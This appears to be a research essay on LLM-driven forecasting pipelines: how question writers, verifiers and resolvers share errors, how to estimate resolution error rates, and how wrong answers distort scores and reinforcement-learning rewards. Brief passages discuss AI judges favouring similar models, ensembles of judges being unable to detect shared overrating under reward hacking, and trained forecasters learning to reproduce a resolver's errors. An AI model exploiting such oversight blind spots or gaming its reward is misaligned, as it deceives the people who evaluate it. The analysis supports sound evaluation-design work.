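For live questions, one agent may both look up the outcome and grade the forecasts, as Codex does in the evaluation of EvoForesight by Chen and colleagues. This saves a step, but an agent that sees a confident forecast before searching may look for evidence to confirm it. The pipeline can prevent this by recording the outcome and its source before the agent receives any forecasts.

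## Errors that question writers and resolvers share

In an automated pipeline, several models handle each question, and each could catch an earlier model's mistake unless it makes the same one. A shared error is a mistake that two models both make on the same question. Because the models agree, nothing marks the question for review.

### How one mistake passes every stage

Here is an invented example. In April, a newspaper reports that a city will open its new tram line on June 28. That is the date of a ceremony for invited guests, and the public cannot ride until July 15. A pipeline might handle the story like this:

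| Stage | What the model does | Why it misses the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Asks whether the line will open to the public by June 30, and names the city's project page as the source | It assumes that a tram line carries passengers from its opening day |
| Ambiguity verifier | Rates the question as clear | The wording is clear to anyone who makes the same assumption |
| Resolvability verifier | Opens the project page and finds an opening date | The page does give a date, but for the ceremony |
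| Resolver | Three agents find "Opened June 28" on the page and answer yes | News reports of the mayor cutting a ribbon seem to confirm it |

The correct answer is no, but the three agents agree on the wrong answer, so no tiebreaker reviews the question. Someone who checked the tram operator's timetable would quickly find the mistake.

In this example the models share an assumption, a web page and a reading of the word "opened", but sharing any one of these can be enough to cause the same error. Models trained on much the same text may have learned the same outdated fact about who holds an office. Agents that use the same search engine may all open the same wrong page.

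Models can also reach the same wrong answer in different ways. Kota describes a Kalshi market on whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*. The correct answer was yes. One model took "Star" to be a performer and answered no. The other two looked for the word and reported that it was missing, although their sources covered the lyrics at length. Counting votes would not reveal these errors, because all three models agreed.

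### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two models are each wrong on a share p of questions. Give each a list with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and let r be the correlation between the lists. Then:

share of questions that both get wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each model errs on 5% of questions and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. In a set the size of FutureSearch's, that is about 46 questions instead of about 4. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, compared with 5% if the errors are independent.

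Shared errors also explain why voting barely helped the three resolvers that Kota tested. Their majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, instead of the 91% expected from independent models that are each right 82% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. By the formula used earlier for questions that depend on the same event, three models with an average correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

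Unanimous answers suffer most. The middle column below is calculated from the three models' individual accuracies:

| Kota's 1,189 questions | If errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers | 662 | 978 |
| Unanimous wrong answers | 7 | 114 |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 99% | 88.3% |

Part of the correlation comes from the fixed set of sources that all three models received. Agents that search for themselves might share fewer errors, but those that all go to the source named in the question would have much the same problem.

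### A case from FutureSearch

FutureSearch's agents did their own searches but could still make the same errors. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions, so all of them would have been wrong on the three questions in the expert's sample that had no valid answer, even though one agent had a different prompt.

The same sample contains an error that passed every stage. In two of the three invalid questions that Bosse and colleagues describe, the question writer named a source that lacked the required data. The full resolver annulled only one of the three, so it must have answered at least one question with such a source. That question had also passed a verifier, which assigned more than 95% confidence that an agent could settle it.

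One case in 100 is too few to estimate a rate. A search turned up no study that directly measures how often question writers and resolvers make the same mistakes, and Bosse and colleagues don't report it. Most of the evidence concerns models that answer exam questions or judge other models' answers.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

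Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5 points. On the second leaderboard, company mattered more than accuracy.

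Models from different companies aren't necessarily different models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, which the comparison will count as a shared error. Models may also make the same errors because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even if both explanations are right, a question set would still be largely exposed to shared errors, because its resolver can choose the same tempting wrong answer as its writer.

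Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where chance means two independent models with the same accuracies. The two models in the earlier example, each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, would agree on 96.2% of yes/no questions instead of 90.5%, so κ is also 0.6. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

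Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both question sets, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that judges favor models that make mistakes like their own. In one example, a large Qwen model estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges still favored similar models after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A verifier may likewise be too lenient toward a question writer that resembles it.

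### Do judges from different companies help?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) is the most relevant test of newer models. It compares judges' choices of the better of two responses with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

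Using models from different companies made almost no difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. On a second dataset, about safety, the averages were 0.42 and 0.32, respectively.

Differences in capability mattered much more. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07 on the first dataset. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were much less accurate. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did best. Adding more independent models therefore helps only if they don't reduce accuracy too much.

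Models share some errors because certain items are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this, the average correlation among the six leading models on the first dataset fell from about 0.44 to 0.28. Much of the correlation therefore doesn't come from a common developer, and changing developers can't be expected to remove it.

Larger groups have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with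 the 99.99% expected under independence.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable, and the test is reasonably comparable to resolving loosely worded questions. The models tended to choose "contradiction" where most people did not, which produced about half of the mistaken labels on the pairs that all nine models got wrong. Several resolvers could similarly agree on too strict a reading of a vague criterion. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

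Research on forecasters seems to show even stronger dependence, but it is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts on 568 questions. However, if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if 30% of events happen and two forecasters give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.78. The reported 0.77 is therefore poor evidence about mistakes that resolvers share.

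### When a model checks its own answer

A pipeline may use the same model as both writer and verifier. The closest measurement of this arrangement comes from a study of medical images, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six small open-weight models answered questions about the images, then checked answers with no indication of which model had written them. On average, a model accepted 71% of its own wrong answers.

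Jin and colleagues found that all six models were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, even after accounting for the fact that some models accept almost anything and some wrong answers are easier to believe. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' mistakes would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When a model that had answered wrongly tried the question again without seeing its earlier answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. The test used medical images, which are very different from news questions, and larger models may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a second, blind attempt by the same model as an independent check.

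*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on answers from 15 models. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, than stronger models did, and verifiers could reject these errors easily. A better question writer should therefore produce fewer bad questions, but the remaining ones may be harder for a verifier to find.

### Why filtering by agreement leaves shared errors

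A common way to clean a question set is to have a second model check it and keep only the questions for which the checker gives the same answer as the writer. Chandak and colleagues did this with a search model for their OpenForesight test set. The filter removes questions that only the writer got wrong, along with correct questions that only the checker got wrong. It keeps a question if both give the same wrong answer.

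In the earlier example, each model errs on 5% of yes/no questions. If their errors were independent, the filter would keep 90.5% of the set, and 0.28% of the kept answers would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would keep 96.2%, and 3.2% of the kept answers would be wrong. A developer who looked only at the rate of agreement would prefer the correlated case, although it has more than ten times as many wrong answers.

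Adding checkers helps only up to a point. Suppose every model errs on 5% of questions, including 2% on which they all give the same wrong answer. Their other errors are independent, and a question stays only if every checker agrees with the writer:

| Checkers | Questions kept | Wrong answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 2.3% |
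| 10 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

The first checker removes most of the errors that only the writer makes. Each later checker mainly discards correct questions by mistake, while the errors that the writer and checkers share remain. The proportion of wrong answers therefore starts to rise again.

Free-text questions are somewhat safer, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. If they name two different wrong ministers, for example, the filter removes the question. The agreement rates that Kim and colleagues measured suggest that this protection is only partial.

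The votes themselves can't reveal what remains. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give numerical scores. In simplified form, each judge's score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's error:

score = q + e

If the true quality q rises by any amount h and every judge's error e falls by h, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same. The same scores could therefore come from judges who are right on average or from judges who all overrate the response. Likewise, three resolvers could all vote yes because the true answer is yes or because they share a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the group or an extra assumption about how the models err. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, over two closely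 related language models.

### Using different models

Models from different companies share many errors, but switching models can still help. At FutureSearch, Claude Opus annulled some questions, but it saw only those on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If Opus replaced one of the three Gemini agents from the start, it could review every question without adding first-round runs. This would probably cost more per run, and more disagreements would need a tiebreaker.

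*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a similar idea on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus review and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than a same-model review.

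The records behind the baseline also have problems. Song excluded one set of self-reviews because its records might not be genuine model output, and the remaining same-model records lack the raw responses. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to add a weak model just because another company made it. Even the better pair of reviews missed 43% of the planted errors.

### Using different evidence

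A program that reads official data can avoid errors that language models share. In the tram example, it could check the operator's timetable feed for the first scheduled departure and would correctly answer no.

The program is independent only if the model that wrote it interpreted the question correctly. A model that wrongly treats the opening ceremony as resolving the question may write a program that reads the ceremony date. Official data can also contain mistakes, and many questions, such as whether two leaders had a serious conversation, have no data feed.

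For those questions, a second resolver can start without the seed article or the links the first one used. It should also trace reports to their origin, because ten newspapers that repeat one press release provide only one piece of evidence.

The work on medical images also suggests asking about a detail that would distinguish the two possible answers. Jin and colleagues had a model identify such a detail, and a fresh run of the model then looked for it without seeing either answer. In a first test, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones. It would therefore be better to review a question that fails the check than to delete it. For the tram line, a fresh agent could be given only the question "When was the first departure with ordinary passengers?"

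### Planting questions and checking unanimous answers

Developers can measure shared errors by planting questions they already know how to handle. Some can have definite answers that are easy to get wrong. Others can be questions that should be rejected or annulled because they contain a false premise, such as the date of an election that nobody has called, or name a source that doesn't publish the required figure.

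Suppose a developer plants 50 flawed questions. The verifier passes 10 of them, and the resolver settles 15 that it should have annulled. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail on about 3 questions (50 × 0.2 × 0.3). If both fail on 9, the verifier is passing many of the questions that the resolver wrongly settles. This comparison requires giving the resolver all 50 questions, including those that the verifier rejected.

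This method is limited because people plant only the faults they can think of. If a language model writes the planted questions, it may leave out the mistakes it shares with the rest of the pipeline. Real failures, such as questions that a platform annulled, are better material when kept in their original wording. They must be recent or obscure enough that the models don't remember what happened.

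People also need to check some of the unanimous answers, which contained more than half of the errors in Kota's test. The models' stated confidence can help them choose which ones. About one in four lower-confidence unanimous answers was wrong, so a reviewer who took 13 minutes per question, FutureSearch's average, would find an error about every 53 minutes. Among higher-confidence unanimous answers, finding one would take about ten hours.

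It therefore makes sense to spend most of the review time on the less confident answers. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the confident ones, because the votes alone don't show how many of those are wrong. They should answer each question before seeing the models' answer or explanation, and should look beyond the pages the models cite. For the tram line, the resolver's explanation would link to the city's project page and quote the opening date correctly, so a reviewer who checked only that link would approve the wrong answer.

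## Measuring the error rate, and what wrong answers do to scores and training

An expert disagreed with FutureSearch's resolver on 4 of 100 questions, which suggests an error rate of about 4%. With so few errors, another random hundred could easily have contained two or six. Anyone who uses the full set needs to know how high the rate might be and how errors at that rate would affect forecasters' scores.

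### Estimating the rate from a sample

Bosse and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before anyone checks an answer. If a reviewer then finds k errors in n questions, the error rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, whose mean is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

For 4 errors in 100 questions, the mean estimate of the error rate is 5/102, or 4.9%, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. The paper's abstract therefore puts the resolver's accuracy at about 95%, although the resolver matched the expert on 96 of the 100 questions. Across all 1,499 questions, the interval corresponds to between 24 and 147 wrong answers.

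Claiming a low error rate takes a larger sample. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of finding no errors in n questions is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149. A developer who checks 149 questions and finds no errors can claim a rate below 2% with 95% confidence. Checking them at 13 minutes each takes about 32 hours. A plan that allows for one error needs 236 questions and 51 hours. The developer has to choose between these plans beforehand, because extending the sample whenever an error turns up makes the test too easy to pass.

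Even a good question set will often fail a check that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 1%, a sample of 149 questions has only a 22% chance of containing no errors.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the resolver is wrong on 3% of yes/no questions and the reviewer, independently, on 2%. They will disagree on about 4.9%, so the disagreement rate overstates the resolver's error rate. If the reviewer relies on the same misleading pages as the resolver, the disagreement rate understates it. Rechecking each disagreement corrects the overstatement but misses errors that both made.

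### Sampling unanimous and disputed answers separately

FutureSearch's three Gemini agents agreed on 1,368 questions and disagreed on 131. A random sample of 100 will contain about nine disputed questions, too few to judge how well the tiebreaker works. It is better to sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group:

overall error rate = (1,368/1,499) × rate for unanimous answers + (131/1,499) × rate for disputed answers

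Suppose a reviewer checks 50 answers from each group and finds 2 errors among the unanimous ones and 10 among the disputed ones. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives an error rate of 0.913 × 4% + 0.087 × 20%, or 5.4%. Pooling the samples without weights would overstate it at 12%.

Equal samples from each group are good for comparing the groups but inefficient for estimating the overall error rate. That estimate is most precise when each group's share of the sample is proportional to the group's size times √(e(1 − e)), where e is its error rate. If 3% of the unanimous answers and 20% of the disputed ones are wrong, a sample of 100 should include about 18 disputed answers. The standard error is then 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample.

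That is a small improvement. Sampling disputed and unanimous answers separately is more useful for showing where people should spend their time. If many disputed answers are wrong, people can settle all 131 in about 28 hours. If they then check 149 unanimous answers and find no errors, they can claim an error rate below about 1.8% for the whole set, after roughly 60 hours of work in total.

### What random errors do to a Brier score

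Suppose that each recorded answer has a chance e of being the opposite of the truth, whatever the question. The resolver will then record a yes for an event with true probability p with probability

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

A forecaster who honestly reports p gets an average score of p(1 − p) when the recorded answer is right and 1 − 3p(1 − p) when it is wrong. Weighting these by 1 − e and e gives

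expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + e(1 − 2p)².

The second term is the cost of the errors. It is zero for a forecast of 50% and largest for forecasts near 0 or 100%. The report that minimizes the expected score is no longer p but p′, the probability that the resolver will record a yes. With 5% of answers reversed:

| True probability | Honest forecaster's expected score, all answers correct | Same, 5% of answers reversed | Report that minimizes the score |
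|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.058 | 94% |

For a forecast of 99%, the wrong answers make the expected score almost six times as high, an increase of 0.048 points. The forecaster can do little about this, since reporting 94% instead would lower the expected score by only 0.0024.

Even this small incentive can reverse a ranking. Suppose events have a true chance of 95%, and one forecaster says 95% while another says 88%. With correct answers, the first forecaster scores better by 0.0049 points per question. With 5% of the answers reversed, the resolver records a yes only 90.5% of the time, and the underconfident forecaster scores better by 0.0014 points. Adding more questions would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

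For a calibrated forecaster, the formula simplifies. If her average score would be B with correct answers, random errors turn it into

e + (1 − 4e)B.

An error rate of 5% shrinks a gap of 0.010 between the scores of two calibrated forecasters to 0.008. Two of the four errors in FutureSearch's sample were reversed answers. If 2% of all FutureSearch's answers are reversed at random, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 would have been roughly 0.124 with correct answers. Errors on that scale hardly affect the ranking of five models that range from 0.134 to 0.179. They matter more as forecasters improve, because at that rate even a forecaster who knew every outcome would score 0.02.

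### The log score punishes wrong answers harder

Some researchers use the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded answer. Lower is again better, but the log score has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score for one question cannot exceed 1. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 if the resolver records a yes and 4.6 if it records a no, so a single wrong answer from the resolver can add as much to the total score as hundreds of good forecasts.

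Paleka and colleagues work out what this does to honest forecasting. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a share e of the answers is reversed at random. An honest forecaster then has an expected log score of ½ + e. Now suppose that she never reports less than t or more than 1 − t, so that with t = 10%, a forecast of 3% becomes 10%. Her expected score is

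½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best limit:

t = 2e / (1 + 2e)

If 5% of the answers are wrong, the best limit, t, is about 9%, so she should never forecast above 91%, even when she is certain. Her expected score improves from 0.550 to 0.545. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an earlier resolver that searched the web, which would put the best limit between 2% and 9%.

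Limiting forecasts is a crude correction. Reporting e + (1 − 2e)p instead would lower the expected score to 0.543, so limiting forecasts achieves about two thirds of the possible gain. Both methods require the forecaster to know the error rate, but this isn't necessary when training a model, because the rewards will push it toward the forecasts that score best on the recorded answers.

Developers can also cap the loss from a single question. In their experiments with a log-score reward, Ye and colleagues did this by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. They point out that a forecaster who thinks an outcome has less than a 0.1% chance then does best by assigning it 0%, because going below 0.1% adds no further penalty. For their main results they used the Brier score, which needs no cap.

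### Errors in one direction

A resolver's mistakes may not be random. In the cases that Kota examined, the models recorded a no because they had found no evidence of an event that had in fact happened. Suppose a resolver misses a share m of the events that happen and never makes the opposite mistake. It will then record a yes with probability (1 − m)p, and an honest forecaster's expected Brier score changes by

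m × p(2p − 1).

This is negative whenever p is below 50%. For events with a 30% chance, a resolver that misses one in ten of those that happen improves the honest forecaster's score from 0.210 to 0.198. A good average score is therefore no evidence that the resolver's answers are right.

The effect on training is worse, because the missed events are likely to be concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose that 40% of questions about whether a notice will appear on an obscure government website should resolve yes, but the resolver finds only 60% of those notices. It will record a yes for 24% of the questions, and a forecaster trained on its answers will learn to predict 24%. The forecaster will look perfectly calibrated on any test that uses the same resolver. On correctly resolved questions, its forecasts are 16 percentage points too low, which worsens its score by an average of 0.026 per question.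 The pipeline's own test gives the same penalty to a forecaster who correctly predicts 40%. Training on more questions of this kind will reinforce the error, because the model is learning to predict the resolver's answers instead of the events.

Random errors do much less harm. They pull every probability toward 50% but leave the order unchanged, and anyone who knows the error rate e can recover the original probability p from the distorted one, p′, with p = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e). They also shrink the differences between recorded frequencies by a factor of 1 − 2e, so estimating a probability near 50% as precisely as without errors takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many questions. At an error rate of 5%, that is 23% more.

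In FutureSearch's results, the models' average forecasts were 8 to 13 percentage points above the share of questions that resolved to yes. Missed events could explain this gap if there were enough of them. If the expert's sample of 100 answers had the same mix as the full set, it contained about 71 noes. The expert found that one of the noes should have been a yes. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for the share of wrong noes extends up to about 7.5%, which would add about 5 points to the true share of yeses. Missed events may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A reviewer could measure this bias properly by sampling the recorded yeses and noes separately.

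### Choosing the reward

Training uses the scoring rule as the reward. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Most of the experiments below use this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on OpenForesight, where the forecaster gives one short answer and the probability q that it is right. They adapted the Brier score so that higher is better. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², so a forecaster that always sets q to 0 scores 0.

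| Reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | Accuracy improved, but the adapted Brier score fell below zero |
| Adapted Brier score | Calibration improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time |
| Sum of the two | Best overall, with "Unknown" down to about 4% |

If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model gives it probability q, the expected reward under the adapted Brier score is 2cq − q². This is highest at q = c, where it equals c². A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth at most 0.0025, hardly more than answering "Unknown". Adding a point for a correct answer raises this to 0.0525. Because the extra point doesn't depend on q, the expected reward is still highest at q = c.

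Wrong recorded answers distort this reward differently from the yes/no version. If a share e of the recorded answers is wrong and no forecast matches them, an answer with a true chance c will count as correct with probability (1 − e)c. When e is 5%, the model learns to assign 76% to an answer whose true chance is 80%. A wrong recorded answer seldom rewards a wrong forecast, unless the forecaster is prone to the same mistake as the question writer. The model that grades the answers can also make errors. Chandak and colleagues graded with Qwen3-4B in training and Llama-4-Scout in testing, so that a forecaster that had learned to exploit the first grader would gain nothing from it in the test.

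The training method can also undermine a sound reward. GRPO takes the reward for each attempt at a question and subtracts the average across attempts, and the standard version then divides by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which probabilities the model learns to report. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model's attempts all lie close to 90%. Under the Brier score, their rewards differ about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference and so gives yes outcomes nine times too much weight. This pushes the model toward about 99%, where wrong answers do the most damage. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made both the Brier score and the log score steadily worse but left accuracy about the same. Ye and colleagues leave the division out, as do Chandak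 and colleagues.

### Results from training on generated questions

The best evidence that more generated questions help comes from Chandak and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model with no earlier reinforcement learning, on increasingly large subsets of OpenForesight. Accuracy and calibration kept improving up to the full set. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points, and the small model overtook Qwen3-235B. This shows that most of the recorded answers are good enough to learn from, but not how many are wrong, because random errors at a rate of a few percent would have slowed the improvement only slightly.

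The main model, OpenForecaster-8B, started from Qwen3-8B. On the 302 test questions, it had a better adapted Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times as large, though several larger models were more accurate. The test questions came from different outlets than the training questions and passed human review, but the same method produced both sets, so the model may have benefited partly from knowing their style. On 449 human-written yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

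In smaller runs, the benefit depended on the question format. Training on 20,000 generated free-text questions improved the adapted Brier score on similar questions from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, improved it only to 0.004.

Chandak and colleagues checked the model's long-range forecasts for contradictions. Their detailed table shows total inconsistency falling by 15% on one measure and 4% on another (their main text gives 44% and 19%). But the probabilities the model gave to an event and to its opposite became *less* consistent, by 46% and 37%. One possible reason is that questions drafted from news nearly always ask about something that happened.

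Because FutureWorld's outcomes arrive a day late, Han and colleagues store each forecast with the searches behind it and calculate the reward afterward as −(f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome. A model that fails to give a valid probability receives −1, the lowest possible reward. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters this way for eight days and tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from one version to the next. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numeric questions, so they had learned more than how often yes/no questions resolve to yes.

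These results suggest that answers read by a program from the original website work well as rewards. But the same programs resolved the training and test questions, so a consistent error in one of them would have affected both, and learning to reproduce it could have looked like forecasting skill. The models could also look up the odds on prediction markets. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, found that hiding the market price on Polymarket questions worsened the Brier scores of leading models by 0.055 to 0.075 and those of a smaller model by about 0.04, several times the effect of any training they tried. Some of FutureWorld's improvement may therefore come from models learning to find and rely on the odds.

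For comparison, Afifi and colleagues trained that smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions written by people, with the market price hidden. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all. Its Brier score of 0.254 beat the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The test was hard because it included only questions with market prices between 10% and 90%. Even so, the model seems to have learned to state its uncertainty better from a small set of human-written questions, with little sign that it learned to tell which events would happen.

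Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air on both kinds of question. They used a reproduction of the OpenForesight method for generated questions and their own system, AlphaBet, for market questions. The reproduction's mixed results, described earlier, are weak evidence either way, because the 95% intervals of the trained and untrained models overlap on both benchmarks. The model trained on preselected passages also searched less at test time, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

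In another experiment, they trained AlphaBet on 1,028 market events, once with one forecast date per event and once with several (3,965 dates in total). The additional dates improved the Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark from 0.668 to 0.626. A developer can therefore get more training out of a small number of well-checked answers, but each wrong answer then distorts about four training examples instead of one.

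### Aiming questions at a forecaster's weaknesses

EvoForesight, the system of Chen and colleagues, uses a forecaster's mistakes to decide what to ask next. One group of agents gathers and stores evidence while a question is still open, and a second group uses it to make the forecast. Once the outcome is known, the system trains only the second group, which has no access to the web because the answer would by then be easy to find there. A separate component, ATHENA, looks for recurring mistakes in the failed forecasts and turns each into written instructions for the question writer, PROMETHEUS. For instance, ATHENA found that the forecaster was weakest on exact numbers and thresholds, so the next questions concentrated on those.

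The steered questions, which had lowered the forecaster's accuracy, also worsened its Brier score from 0.52 to 0.58, on a version of the score that can exceed 1. But they were slightly better for training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own successful forecasts, once with ordinary questions and once with the steered ones. Training on the steered questions lowered the Brier score by a further 1.6% and the typical percentage error on numeric questions by 4%. These gains depend on the recorded answers being right.

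Steering by mistakes has a weakness that becomes more serious as the forecaster improves. When the recorded answer is wrong, a correct forecast looks like a failure. If the forecaster is right on a share a of yes/no questions and the resolver is wrong, independently, on a share e, the proportion of apparent failures that are really the resolver's errors is

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)).

With 5% of the answers wrong:

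| Forecaster's true accuracy | Apparent failures caused by wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 95% | 50% |

Errors in the answers hardly matter when the forecaster is 60% accurate, but at 95% accuracy they would account for half of its apparent weaknesses. The question writer would then start to produce more of the kinds of questions the resolver gets wrong.

In Chen and colleagues' test, the forecaster's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on steered and ordinary questions. This is good evidence against a large number of random errors, but weaker evidence against consistent ones. Codex both drafts some of the questions and looks up the outcomes, so it could repeat the same misinterpretation in both steps.

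A developer can reduce the problem by having people check a sample of the failures before the system learns from them. Checking failures is also an efficient way to find wrong answers in a test set, but if reviewers recheck only the questions that one forecaster got wrong, every correction will improve that forecaster's score. They need to choose questions regardless of who answered them correctly, or recheck the failures of every forecaster in the comparison.

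### Adding wrong answers on purpose

None of these teams reports, among its main results, an experiment that deliberately added wrong answers to a training set. The closest is Chandak and colleagues' filtering experiment, which tested removing answer leakage and several other faults but did not test removing wrong answers alone. Conclusions about how wrong answers affect trained forecasters therefore rest on the derivations above, which assume that the model learns exactly what the rewards favor.

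A direct test would not be hard to run. It could use 10,000 yes/no questions that a program settles from official data, since checking that many answers by hand would take more than 2,000 hours. Researchers would train three copies of a model with 0%, 5% and 20% of the answers reversed at random. They would train a fourth with as many errors as the 5% run, all of them yeses changed to noes in one subject, and then test every model on correct answers. If the derivations hold, the model trained with 20% random errors should report about 79% when the true chance is 99%. The model trained on one-sided errors should give forecasts that are too low in the affected subject and be well calibrated elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues' final run, with about 54,000 questions, took roughly 1,000 hours on H100 processors, so each of these runs might take about 200 hours.
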